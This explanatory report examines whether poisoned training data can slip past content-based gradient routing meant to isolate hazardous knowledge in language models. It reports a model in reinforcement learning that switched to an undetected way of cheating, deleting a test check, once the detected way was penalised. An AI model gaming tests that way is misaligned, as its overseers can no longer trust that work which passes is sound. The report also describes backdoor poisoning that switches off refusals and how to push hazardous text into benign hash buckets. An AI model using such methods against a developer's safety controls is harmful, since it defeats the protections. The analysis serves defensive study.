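# Can poisoned training data evade content-based routing of parameter updates?

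## Routed training and the attack in question

In content-based routing of parameter updates, the content of each training example determines which part of a neural network that example can change. Its main proposed use is to control hazardous knowledge. For example, a developer could reserve a small part of a language model for virology, let virology texts change only that part, and delete it before releasing the model to the public. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the technique that most of this work builds on.

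The router is the component that sorts the training examples. It can be a classifier, a clustering, or a hash function that gives each text a short code. Every router makes mistakes, and an outsider who can add text to the training data might cause mistakes on purpose, with examples that the router sorts as harmless but that still teach something hazardous.

### One training step

A language model is a very large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss measures how wrong the prediction was. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, so a probability of 0.2 means a loss of 1.61 and a probability of 0.5 a loss of 0.69. The gradient has one entry per parameter, which gives the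 rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. Training moves each parameter a little in the opposite direction:

new value = old value − learning rate × gradient

With a learning rate of 0.01 and a gradient of 2, a parameter at 0.50 moves to 0.48. Routing puts one more factor into the formula, a mask that depends on the example:

new value = old value − learning rate × mask × gradient

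A mask of 1 leaves the update as it was, and a mask of 0 cancels it.

An experiment by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, is a good running example. They trained a model of 64 million parameters on 1.2 billion tokens of simple children's stories, in English and in Spanish translation. Spanish stood in for hazardous knowledge, so they wanted a model that was good at English and bad at Spanish. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units (the two sorts of component that make up a layer) for Spanish. These are the removable parameters, and the rest are the kept parameters. Spanish stories updated only the removable parameters and the table of word vectors, which English stories also updated. After training, they set the removable parameters to zero, a step known as ablation.

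A two-parameter version of that model has a kept parameter at 0.50 and a removable one at 0.30. A Spanish story produces gradients of 2 and −1 for them. If the router classifies the story as Spanish, the masks are 0 and 1, so the kept parameter stays at 0.50 and the removable one moves to 0.31. Ablation then removes what the model learned from the story. If the router classifies the story as English, the masks swap, the kept parameter moves to 0.48, and ablation doesn't undo the change. The attacker wants to cause many such changes to the kept parameter.

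Spanish is a convenient stand-in because it is harmless and anyone can recognise it. It is also an easy case for the router because Spanish and English stories have few words in common, whereas hazardous biology shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary biology.

### Embeddings and buckets

Many routers do not work on words directly. An encoder, itself a neural network, first turns each text into a vector of numbers, its embedding, in such a way that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

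cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose two Spanish stories have the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), and an English story has (4, −3). The two Spanish stories have a similarity of 0.96, while the first Spanish story and the English one have a similarity of 0.

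A bucket is a set of examples that the router treats alike. A simple router might put every text with a similarity of at least 0.7 to (3, 4) into the hazard bucket and everything else into the benign bucket. Examples in the hazard bucket update removable parameters, and examples in the benign bucket update parameters that are kept. This router correctly puts the second Spanish story in the hazard bucket and the English one in the benign bucket. But a Spanish story with the embedding (5, 0) would score only 0.6, so the router would wrongly put it in the benign bucket.

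Cloud and colleagues routed the training signal for one word, "California", into a single reserved dimension of a model. After training, they ranked the model's vocabulary by cosine similarity to that dimension. Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Florida ranked just below "California" and its variants, although they had routed none of these. The dimension had also picked up related words, an early sign of the effect called absorption, which matters a good deal for what happens to examples that the router misses.

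Much of the published work uses a simpler router than this, or none. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) routes each text by a label fixed in advance according to its source dataset. A forum experiment, *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, is a rare attempt to choose the route using vectors from the model itself. On the open web, though, billions of pages need labels, and only an automatic system that reads the text can produce them.

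### Why not just delete the hazardous data?

Developers can and do filter training data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, and the models kept their beneficial capabilities.

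Labels are imperfect. Shilov and colleagues cite a hazardous-biology classifier with a recall of 98%, meaning it found 98 of every 100 hazardous documents, and a precision of 44%, meaning more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Filtering with it discarded over 8% of the training data. When filtering removes a harmless document by mistake, no user gets a model trained on it, and a hazardous document that gets through trains the whole network. Routing reduces the effects of both errors. The full version of the model still learns from anything flagged by mistake, and unlabeled hazardous examples tend to update the removable parameters anyway.

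Roland and colleagues tested this by taking the labels off half of their data. To express how much of a hazardous subject survived, they looked up how far into its own training an ordinary model had reached the same loss. For the routed model after ablation the answer was 60% of the way, and for a filtered model 85%. (Neither figure could come near zero, since general command of the language helps with any subject.)

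One training run can also serve users with different permissions. Roland and colleagues gave a model of 800 million parameters four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each module can be on or off, so a single run produces 16 versions of the model, whereas filtering would need 16 runs. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, did something similar with existing large models. They moved hazardous knowledge into newly added "experts", blocks of parameters that such a model activates only for some tokens. Authorised users would get the full model, and the public would get a version without those blocks. Removing the blocks from one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions by 48.4 points and changed a general-knowledge score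 by less than 3.

According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the work of Roland and colleagues, the company had not applied the method to any production model and was not sure it ever would.

Filtering is also vulnerable to the attack. An example that fools a classifier gets past a filter built on that classifier just as easily, and a filtered model has no removable parameters to absorb any of what the example teaches. Developers therefore need to know how badly routing fails compared with filtering that uses the same classifier, not just that routing can fail.

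### Random misses, chosen misses and attacks on the router

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. Such an example is a poison, and what the attacker means it to teach is its payload. Hazardous text can end up with a benign route in three ways, which are easy to confuse.

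A random miss is an ordinary classifier error, such as failing to recognize a Spanish story because it is very short or full of English names. Shilov and colleagues imitated these misses by withholding the label from a set share of the Spanish stories.

A chosen miss is a Spanish story that an attacker wrote or selected because the router sorts it as English. Random misses are roughly a sample of ordinary Spanish, so most of them resemble stories that the router caught, whereas chosen misses may all share the one peculiarity that causes the router to misclassify them and may resemble nothing the removable parameters learned from. Results on missing labels therefore may not hold for chosen misses. In a post on their work, Roland and colleagues list as an open question how the method behaves when label errors "aren't random and independent from the data".

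In an attack on the router itself, the attacker poisons the data that the developer uses to build the router, for instance with Spanish stories marked as English or texts that shift a cluster's boundary. The router then gives ordinary Spanish stories a benign route, including ones the attacker never touched. NIST dates similar poisoning of spam filters to 2008 and also lists attacks on malware clustering. A chosen miss, by contrast, leaves the router unchanged and exploits errors it already makes. For the router, this is what NIST calls evasion, a change to a finished system's input that produces a wrong output. It is poisoning only for the language model. Research on fooling finished encoders and hash functions is therefore relevant to the question.

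In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor whose misses were neither random nor chosen by an attacker. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on small arithmetic programming tasks in which it could cheat. The monitor always caught one way of cheating, replacing the test with a trivial one, and never caught another, deleting a check from the test. When the researchers penalised whatever the monitor flagged, the model switched to the undetected method and used it on about 26% of attempts. When they used the monitor only to choose which parameters to update, and then ablated the removable ones, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero. A router with a systematic blind spot can therefore still be useful. The result is weaker evidence about attackers, because nothing in the routed training rewarded the model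 for escaping the monitor, and so the undetected kind of cheating hardly arose. An attacker who searches for text that passes the router restores the pressure to evade it.

### What the attacker knows and controls

How hard it is for an attacker to produce a chosen miss depends on what they can see. Four levels of visibility cover most cases, and they fit roughly into NIST's three classes.

| The attacker has | What this allows in the story example | NIST's class |
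|---|---|---|
| No knowledge of the router | Write many varied Spanish stories and hope that some pass | Black-box |
| Query access | Submit drafts to the router and keep those that come back as English | Black-box |
| A copy of the encoder | Compute embeddings privately and guess where the buckets end | Gray-box |
| Full access to router, model and training data | Check every draft against the exact rule, with the defences in view | White-box |

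Query access is less plausible here than for a chatbot, because a router runs inside the developer's data pipeline and someone who writes a web page doesn't see its output. It becomes more plausible if the developer uses the same classifier to screen users' requests. An attacker may also have a copy of the encoder if the developer used a public one. Full access is rare in practice. According to NIST, researchers study it mainly to test systems against a worst-case adversary.

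The cheapest way to poison training data is to put text on the public web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes two ways such text can reach a training set. The first, split-view poisoning, works because many datasets are lists of web addresses, and the content behind an address can change after the list is published, for example when someone buys an expired domain. In the second, frontrunning, the attacker controls no site but can predict when a snapshot will be taken and edit a page just before it. This is possible on Wikipedia, whose official snapshots go through the articles in a documented order.

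An attacker can also supply data directly, as a company that licenses text or a contractor who writes it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who provide fine-tuning data (the smaller, curated sets for later training), but add that the feasibility of this is less well studied. A supplier controls more text, and more of its form, than someone who edits web pages. Neither can set the label, because a content-based router assigns it based on the text, regardless of the source.

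### Two payloads

An attacker may want the released model to contain certain knowledge or to behave a certain way on cue. The second is called a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a particular phrase appears in its input. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters that produced gibberish after a trigger. A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. In separate fine-tuning experiments, they trained a model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise.

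They used no routing, but a router that detects virology would probably not flag such poisons. A document that pairs an odd phrase with gibberish contains no virology, so the attacker needs almost no extra effort to have it routed as benign. The attacker's gain is still limited, because a trigger that switches off refusals cannot bring out knowledge that ablation has removed.

When the payload is knowledge, the poison has to contain the facts in some form the model can learn from, but those are the facts the router is designed to detect. The figure of 250 documents also does not carry over, because a link between one phrase and one response is far less to learn than a language or a branch of biology. Whoever writes the poison already has the knowledge in it, so the attacker gains only if other people can then get it from the model, or if the model combines scattered pieces into something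 that no single author had.

### Four conditions for success

For either payload, the attack succeeds only if all of the following hold.

1. The router gives the poison a benign route.
2. The poison, in the form that gets this route, still teaches its payload.
3. The kept parameters store enough of the payload for it to survive ablation.
4. Nobody detects the poison or its effect in time to remove it before release.

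The attack needs all four conditions, so it can be no more likely than the least likely of them. If three conditions each held 90% of the time and the fourth held 5% of the time, the attack would succeed at most 5% of the time. The verdict therefore depends on the least likely condition, which may differ between the two payloads.

The conditions also interfere with one another. Rewording a Spanish story until its embedding leaves the hazard bucket may remove much of the Spanish it was supposed to teach. Even if one sound experiment shows that a text can fool an encoder and another shows how much a model learns from missed examples, they don't show that a single text would both fool the encoder and teach the model.

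## How training methods decide which parameters an example updates

The router first assigns each example to a bucket, and an update rule then determines which parameters the examples in that bucket update. A developer can change either step alone, for instance by replacing a keyword list with a neural classifier while keeping the same update rule. Someone who writes poisoned text can influence only the bucket assignment, but the update rule determines how much they gain when an example is put in the wrong bucket.

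### Gradient routing: masks on the backward pass

Training computes gradients by backpropagation. It starts at the loss and works backwards through the network, passing derivatives from each unit to the units that feed it. Cloud and colleagues put the mask inside this backward pass. Suppose an intermediate value v in the network feeds several later values u. For each training example, every connection from v to a u gets a weight α, and the routed derivative D of the loss is

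D(v) = sum over all u of α(v,u) × D(u) × ∂u/∂v

The recursion starts from D = 1 at the loss. The signal that reaches v is the sum of the signals from everything v feeds, each multiplied by a weight α that depends on the example. If every α is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation, and an α of 0 blocks its connection.

For example, let v feed two values with D(u) of 3 and 2, and let ∂u/∂v be 1 and 0.5. Ordinary backpropagation gives 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. Setting the first α to 0 reduces the sum to 1, and everything upstream of v receives that smaller signal. The model's prediction stays the same because the α weights affect only the backward pass.

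The code is short. Where a layer outputs an activation a, the program substitutes

mask × a + (1 − mask) × stop(a)

Here stop(a) equals a, but the software treats it as a constant when computing gradients. The sum therefore always equals a, and its derivative with respect to a equals the mask. If the activation is 0.8 and the mask is 0, the layer still passes on 0.8, but no gradient flows back through it.

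Cloud and colleagues remove a capability with a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate. They first add neurons with random starting values to some layers. Then they train the model from scratch, lowering the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers on selected tokens of the unwanted text. Sometimes they make this rate negative, which pushes those neurons away from predicting the text. Finally, they delete the added neurons and train briefly on benign text to repair the damage.

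Deleting the neurons that hold routed knowledge can do large damage to a model's other abilities. In a model of 0.7 billion parameters, researchers routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss on virology text by 1.69, but it raised the loss on ordinary educational web pages by 1.94. The removal looked selective only after 32 steps of repair. The researchers then retrained the model on two virology documents to test whether the knowledge came back easily. Even after this retraining, the loss was still 0.18 above the original on virology, compared with 0.03 above it on the web pages.

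### SGTM: three treatments

Shilov and colleagues used Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) on the Spanish stories, a variant that masks the gradients of parameters instead of activations. The program computes every gradient as usual and then sets those of the kept parameters to zero. This avoids two problems with masking activations. First, a mask on a layer's hidden units protects only one of the two weight matrices in a typical layer. It stops the signal before it reaches the matrix that precedes the hidden units, but the matrix after them lies between the hidden units and the loss, so hazardous text still updates it. Second, masking activations interrupts the signal on its way to earlier layers, which distorts the gradients of the parameters that are supposed to learn.

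SGTM has three treatments, where the toy model of the previous section had two. Write k for the kept parameters, r for the removable ones, η for the learning rate, and g(k, r) for the gradient when the network predicts with both sets:

- Labelled hazardous: r ← r − η × g_r(k, r), and k doesn't change.
- Unlabelled: r ← r − η × g_r(k, r) and k ← k − η × g_k(k, r).
- Labelled benign: k ← k − η × g_k(k, 0), and r doesn't change.

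The zero in the last rule means that SGTM sets the removable parameters to zero while the network predicts an example labelled benign. This trains the kept parameters to work without the removable ones, as they must after ablation.

In the toy model, the kept parameter was at 0.50 and the removable one at 0.30, with gradients of 2 and −1 and a learning rate of 0.01. Suppose that switching off the removable parameter makes the prediction worse and raises the kept parameter's gradient to 3. The same Spanish story then has these effects:

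| Label the story gets | Removable parameter while predicting | Kept parameter afterwards | Removable parameter afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | On | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Unlabelled | On | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Benign | Off | 0.47 | 0.30 |

An attacker should therefore prefer that the router label a Spanish story benign rather than leave it unlabelled. The removable parameters still help predict an unlabelled story, so they can absorb some of what the model learns from it, but they are off for a story labelled benign and can't absorb anything. Cloud and colleagues found no absorption in DEMix, an older design that gives each domain its own block of parameters and runs only one block per layer at a time. This is consistent with their explanation of absorption, which requires the specialised parameters to help predict the examples that the labels missed.

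The unlabelled group is meant for examples the classifier is unsure about. In the experiments it was mostly a random sample of harmless text, 75% of the English stories in one case and 90% of the non-biology Wikipedia articles in another. When Shilov and colleagues simulated Spanish stories that the classifier had missed, they put those in the unlabelled group too. Their main results on missing labels therefore show what happens when the classifier leaves an example unlabelled, which is a milder failure than an attacker getting the example labelled as harmless.

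### GRAM: a core and its modules

The method of Roland and colleagues, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), places several small modules beside the main block, or core, in each layer, with one module per hazardous domain. For an input h, the layer computes

output = core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. GRAM sets these values for a whole batch at a time, according to the batch's label. Two probabilities control how strictly it separates the domains.

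For a virology batch, the core and the virology module both run. The virology module always updates, and the core updates with probability p_as, which Roland and colleagues call auxiliary spread. For a batch of general text, the core always updates. With probability p_cr, or core robustness, one randomly chosen module also runs and updates, so that the core learns to work whether or not a module is on. With c for the core's parameters, v for the virology module's and w for those of a random module:

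- Virology batch: v ← v − η × g_v, and with probability p_as also c ← c − η × g_c.
- General batch: c ← c − η × g_c, and with probability p_cr also w ← w − η × g_w.

A parameter with a gradient of zero can still change under a common optimiser such as AdamW, because AdamW uses running averages of past gradients. SGTM and GRAM deal with this by giving each set of parameters its own optimiser.

In the 800-million-parameter model with four modules, p_as was 0.5 and p_cr was 0.2. Half of the correctly labelled virology batches therefore also updated the core, so even with a perfect router, some virology data updates the kept parameters. A higher p_as makes the full model better at virology but weakens the separation.

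If a virology batch were labelled "general", it would always update the core, but the virology module would take part with a probability of only 0.2 × 1/4, or 5%. For an unlabelled batch, GRAM runs and updates the core and every module, so the right module can always absorb part of what is learned. As with SGTM, leaving data unlabelled when the router is uncertain does less harm than labelling it wrongly.

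### What strict separation costs

A stricter alternative is to block hazardous text from updating the core at all. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) tested this kind of separation on repeated text, to stop a model from memorising it word for word. The experiment trained a small model on 20,000 children's stories that each appeared once and 100 stories that appeared 128 times each. The repeated stories could update only a reserved set of neurons, and the other stories could update only the remaining neurons.

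The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one and performed clearly worse on new stories, even with all its neurons in place. Deleting the reserved neurons made it worse still, and the harm from deletion grew as training went on. The researchers attribute this to co-adaptation. A gradient mask doesn't stop the reserved neurons from contributing to predictions, so the other neurons learn to rely on them. For a simplified linear network, they proved that deleting the reserved neuron does not give the same model as never training on the repeated example.

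The experiment is a hard case for masking because the repeated stories were ordinary ones, so the mask withheld useful general text from most of the network. A general-purpose model loses less if its core sees little virology. SGTM and GRAM also counter co-adaptation by training the kept parameters on some of the benign text with the removable ones off. SGTM does this only for text labelled benign, which was 25% of the English stories and 10% of the non-biology articles. GRAM does it for every general batch in which no module runs, or 80% of general batches at a p_cr of 0.2. Both methods slowed general learning only modestly. SGTM needed 5 to 6% more computation to reach the same performance on general Wikipedia topics. In a test of GRAM on children's stories, the core performed as well as an ordinary model that had completed 94% of its training, while filtered models matched one that had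 completed 96%.

The finding by Ghosal and colleagues doesn't rule out routing, but it explains why practical designs leave some paths open between hazardous text and the kept parameters, and those paths also benefit an attacker.

### Masks drawn from an identifier

The alternative that Ghosal and colleagues proposed, also called Memorization Sinks, doesn't mask gradients. Every sequence of text gets an identifier, and a fixed function of that identifier switches on some neurons from a shared pool, the sinks, and switches off the rest of the pool. The other neurons, 70% of those in the affected layers in the main small experiment, run and learn on every sequence. In symbols, the layer multiplies each activation by a mask:

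activation = mask(identifier) × activation

A neuron that is off contributes nothing to the prediction and gets no update. Memorised text collects in the sinks because other sequences keep overwriting what the shared neurons learned about a particular story, but rarely update the same combination of sinks. Once the sinks predict the story well, little error remains for the shared neurons to learn from.

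Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, extended the idea from repeated sequences to sources and called their models NULLs. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia, treating each of about six million articles as a source. The article's title seeds a pseudo-random number generator, which picks 100 sink neurons from a pool of 8,000 in each layer. Another 500 neurons are always on. Two articles therefore share an average of 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 sink neurons per layer, however similar their texts are, whereas an embedding-based router is meant to treat similar texts alike.

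Assigning masks by identifier defeats the simplest form of the attack, since rewording a text doesn't change its mask. When the researchers switched off an article's sinks, the model lost most of the facts found only in that article but kept the facts that other articles also contained. They intended this, because deleting one article shouldn't delete a whole subject. But an attacker could presumably exploit it by publishing the same lesson under many identifiers, so that the shared neurons store the lesson, and wouldn't have to fool a classifier. Ghosal and colleagues tried to recover deleted text from finished models through prompts and fine-tuning, but these attacks didn't involve poisoned training data.

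Routing also depends on content when people use the model, because a user's prompt has no article title. NULLs embed the prompt and activate the sinks of the source with the most similar embedding.

### Source labels, keywords and classifiers

The simplest way to route an example is by a label that comes with the data, such as its source. Roland and colleagues took virology text from Europe PMC, a repository of life-science papers, and nuclear physics text partly from a US Department of Energy repository. Changing the text does not change such a label. However, a trusted repository may hold both hazardous and harmless papers.

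The simplest content-based router is a list of keywords. In their main comparison of removal methods, Cloud and colleagues treated a children's story as unwanted if it contained "forest", "tree" or "woodland" (or a plural), which covered 20% of the stories. In their virology experiment, they routed each token without considering the words around it. They describe this as surprisingly effective, but expect that some problems will require routing based on whole sequences.

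Classifiers can take more context into account. For their Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia's own topic classifier, which covers 64 topics, and gave each article its highest-scoring topic. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. Because each article gets only one label, an article on medicine that explains a good deal of biology still counts as medicine. In a sense, the router misclassifies parts of many articles even without an attacker.

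The figures quoted earlier for the accuracy of a real router on hazardous text, 44% precision at 98% recall, need a correction. Shilov and colleagues attribute them to a classifier, but the original source, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), reports them for a list of keywords. A language model extracted the terms from papers on hazardous biology, and the final list had 6,178, including "coronaviruses" and "memory b cells". Ordinary biology papers contain many such terms, so false alarms are unsurprising. On a second test set, the list reached 58% precision, again at 98% recall.

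These percentages depend heavily on the test documents. The list's precision, recall and overall accuracy (55%) together imply that about 36% of the documents in the first test were hazardous. Hazardous documents make up a far smaller share of the web, but so do biology papers that resemble them, so neither precision figure can be used to estimate the rate of false alarms in a real training set. The recall figure is somewhat more applicable, but only to hazardous documents like those in the test, and attackers have a strong incentive to write different ones.

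The list was the first stage of O'Brien and colleagues' full pipeline. Documents with at least two listed terms went on to a neural classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. The classifier examined long documents in chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk scored above a threshold, which the researchers set low, at about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the late phase of training where they compared the two approaches, the list alone removed 9.4% of documents, and the list and classifier together removed 5.0%.

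A second stage of this kind can reduce false alarms, but it can't recover anything the first stage missed. About 92% of the main training documents never got past the first stage, so the keyword list alone determined their routing. Developers use this arrangement because neural classifiers are expensive to run on hundreds of millions of documents.

### Clusters and hashes of embeddings

A router can also group texts by similarity without first defining a hazard. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) did this in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining Through Model Sharding* to make training without backpropagation more efficient. They represented each sequence by its word frequencies, compressed these to 128 numbers, and divided the sequences into clusters of similar size. They trained a separate small network on each cluster, and up to 256 of these networks made up the full model. The same clusters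 later determined which networks responded to a new text.

A second experiment with NULLs may be the closest existing design to a content-based safety router. Ghosal and colleagues sorted a large sample of web text into 5,000 clusters by meaning, added the seven Harry Potter books as one more cluster, and used each text's cluster as its source identifier. With the sinks for the books switched off, the model predicted the books about as well as a model that had never seen them. A text's content determined its cluster, and the pseudo-random mask then determined the neurons for that cluster. A developer could adapt this to hazards by inspecting 5,000 clusters, instead of billions of pages, and marking the dangerous ones. But the researchers assigned the books to their cluster by hand, so the result shows that removal works for a known cluster, not that clustering would have found every passage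 about Harry Potter on the web.

Hashing would replace clusters with short codes. A locality-sensitive hash tends to give similar vectors the same code. In one common type, each bit records which side of a dividing line the embedding falls on. For the story embeddings from the previous section, the first bit could be 1 if x + y is positive, and the second could be 1 if 2y − x is positive. The Spanish stories at (3, 4) and (4, 3) would then both get the code 11, and the English story at (4, −3) would get 10. The awkward Spanish story at (5, 0) would also get 10, so it would again end up in the benign bucket.

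Semantic hashing is fast because computing a code takes a few multiplications and looking up its bucket takes almost no time. But it has only been proposed as a way to decide which parameters hazardous text may update, and the safety methods described above rely on source labels, keywords, classifiers or clusters instead. Evidence about how easily someone could force a text into a chosen hash bucket therefore has to come from systems built for other purposes, mainly search.

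### Activations and gradients

All of these routers use the text of an example to decide where its updates go. A developer could instead use the model's internal activations or the gradient that the example produces. Gradients seem the natural choice because they measure how an example would change the model, which is what ultimately matters.

In *GradientSpace*, Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity of embeddings and the similarity of gradients for 500 pairs of sentences, using a language model with 7 billion parameters, and found little correlation between the two measures. They then clustered training examples by gradient and trained a separate adapter, a small set of added parameters, on each cluster. On a mix of finance, fiction, code and mathematics, accuracy was 59.1%, compared with 53.3% for clusters based on embeddings and 38.3% for random clusters. They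 aimed to improve performance and did not address safety.

If embeddings are poor predictors of gradients, a text might have a benign embedding and still update the model much as hazardous text would. The first two conditions for a successful attack would then be easier to meet together. However, in the same work, Sridharan and colleagues trained a small text encoder to choose the right adapter for a new input, using the gradient clusters as labels, and it was right 99.4% of the time. The text can therefore be used to predict the gradient cluster for broad subjects. It is unknown whether this also works for the much finer distinction between hazardous and ordinary biology, and none of these inputs came from someone trying to mislead the encoder.

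Comparing gradients directly was also slower, taking about two seconds per input compared with four milliseconds for the encoder. The gap would be smaller during training, which computes gradients anyway, though usually for a whole batch rather than each example.

The 2026 forum experiment with steering vectors tested activations and gradients as routers for a safety purpose, which was to isolate cheating on programming problems. A model could cheat by overwriting the function that tested its solution. A steering vector is a direction in the model's internal activations, in this case the average difference between cheating and honest solutions to the same problems. Solutions that pointed far enough in that direction would update a removable adapter.

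Cheating fell from 32% of attempts to zero after ablation, but a vector made from texts about vampires and werewolves did just as well. To speed up the experiment, the author had added cheating solutions that the model had not written, and almost any meaningful direction could separate these from the model's own solutions. The router was sorting solutions by their source, which happened to coincide with cheating in that setting.

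Without that shortcut, the vectors were poor classifiers. On a score from 0 to 1 that weights precision more heavily than recall, no vector built without labels from the actual training attempts exceeded 0.5, whether it used activations or gradients. Even a direction fitted to the true labels reached only 0.69, so relying on a single direction caused much of the problem.

The author then dropped the router and only gave two adapters different starting values, one of them tilted towards cheating, hoping that absorption would sort the updates between them. Deleting the tilted adapter reduced cheating from 53% to about 20%. But a control with the tilt reversed ended at 22%. That difference is small for a test on 32 problems, so the direction of the tilt may have contributed little.

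## Forcing a chosen bucket in learned and locality-sensitive hashes

To get hazardous text past a hash-based router, an attacker has to make the text hash to a benign bucket. The evidence on how hard this is comes from attacks on systems that use hashes to search images, scan photographs and reuse chatbot answers.

### Random hyperplanes

The two-bit code in the previous section recorded on which side of two lines an embedding fell. In more dimensions, hyperplanes replace the lines. Each has a normal, a vector r at right angles to it, and the bit for an embedding z is

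bit = 1 if r · z ≥ 0, otherwise 0

The developer draws the normals at random. Two embeddings at an angle θ then agree on any one bit with probability

1 − θ/π

or 1 − θ/180 with the angle in degrees. *Beyond Semantic Narrowing* (2026), a paper on watermarks for machine-written text, gives a short proof. Only the flat plane that contains both vectors matters, and a hyperplane separates them exactly when it cuts through the angle between them. With K independent hyperplanes there are 2^K buckets, and two embeddings share one with probability (1 − θ/π)^K, as *ZK-Value* (2026) sets out. For 16 bits and 65,536 buckets:

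| Angle between embeddings | Agreement on one bit | Agreement on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | 8/9 | (8/9)^16 ≈ 15% |
| 60° | 2/3 | (2/3)^16 ≈ 0.15% |

The collision probabilities describe the random draw of the hyperplanes, for two embeddings fixed beforehand. *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms* (Charikar, 2002) defines a locality-sensitive hashing scheme as a family of functions from which a random member gives two objects the same hash with a probability equal to their similarity. Once the hyperplanes are drawn, the hash is no longer random, so an attacker who knows them can choose hazardous text that shares a bucket with benign text even if the two embeddings are not very similar.

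In the toy example, the Spanish story at (4, 3) has the code 11. It lies 36.9° above the horizontal axis, and the second dividing line, 2y = x, lies at 26.6°. Rotating the story toward the axis by slightly more than 10° moves it across that line and changes its code to 10, which belongs to the benign bucket. An attacker who knows the lines can make this change every time, whereas a rotation of the same size would change the code only about 11% of the time if the lines were drawn at random afterwards.

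Larger embeddings give the attacker more room to change an embedding without changing its code. With 16 hyperplanes and an embedding of 384 entries, a common size for small text encoders, the code depends only on the part of the embedding that lies along the 16 normals, typically about 4% of its squared length. An attacker who could set the embedding freely could keep that part and reverse the rest. The result would point about 156° away from the original and have exactly the same code, although the formula gives two vectors that far apart less than a one in 100 trillion chance of sharing a code. This example shows what the hash allows, but real texts don't produce every possible vector, so an attacker may not be able to move the embedding of a real text that far.

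### Why similar texts have to collide

A cryptographic hash is collision-resistant, meaning nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. This is partly due to the avalanche effect, which in its strict form means that flipping one input bit flips each output bit with 50% probability. A router can't use a hash like that, because changing a comma in a virology paper would send the paper to an unrelated bucket.

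Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, describe this conflict in semantic caches and conclude that semantic caching is inherently open to collision attacks. A semantic cache stores a chatbot's answers and reuses one when a new question's embedding is close enough to that of an earlier question, which saves the cost of running the model. Looser matching saves more money but produces more wrong matches.

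The conflict is real, but that conclusion goes further than the argument supports. A story and its light paraphrase should collide, and this harms nobody. The attacker needs a collision between texts with different meanings, and a hash might conceivably allow the harmless kind and still make the harmful kind infeasible to find. Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on false matches:

share of matches that are wrong ≥ 1 − (share of questions the stored answer fits) / (share of questions that match)

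If a stored answer fits 1% of questions and the cache returns it for 2%, at least half of those matches are wrong. This lower bound holds for ordinary questions without an attacker, and it doesn't measure how hard it is to produce a particular wrong match. The paper's experiments are much better evidence of vulnerability than the bound.

### Hashes that resist an adversary

Cryptographers have studied whether a hash can preserve similarity and also resist attack. *Adversarially Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions* (Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) studies hashes that let anyone compute a property of two inputs, such as whether they are close, from their hashes alone. The usual guarantee is that for any two inputs fixed in advance, a randomly drawn hash almost never gives the wrong answer. Under the paper's strongest definition, the adversary sees the full description of the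 hash before choosing the inputs, and the hash is robust if every efficient adversary has at most a negligible probability of finding a pair that gives the wrong answer.

They built such a hash for Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings of bits differ. A small version cuts a 12-bit string into four pieces of three bits and replaces each piece with its cryptographic hash. If two strings differ in one position, three of the four hashed pieces still match. If they differ in ten positions, all four pieces differ, because three pieces hold only nine bits. An attacker could make distant strings look close only by finding different pieces with the same cryptographic hash, which is assumed to be infeasible. The real construction uses many overlapping pieces, each longer than its hash, so that the output is shorter than the input.

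So a hash can preserve locality and still resist harmful collisions, at least for this kind of distance. Random hyperplanes don't resist them. Boyle and colleagues point out that a linear hash fails as soon as the adversary sees it, because the adversary can solve a system of linear equations to find distant inputs with the same output. A hyperplane code is the sign of a linear function, and the reversed embedding above exploits the same weakness.

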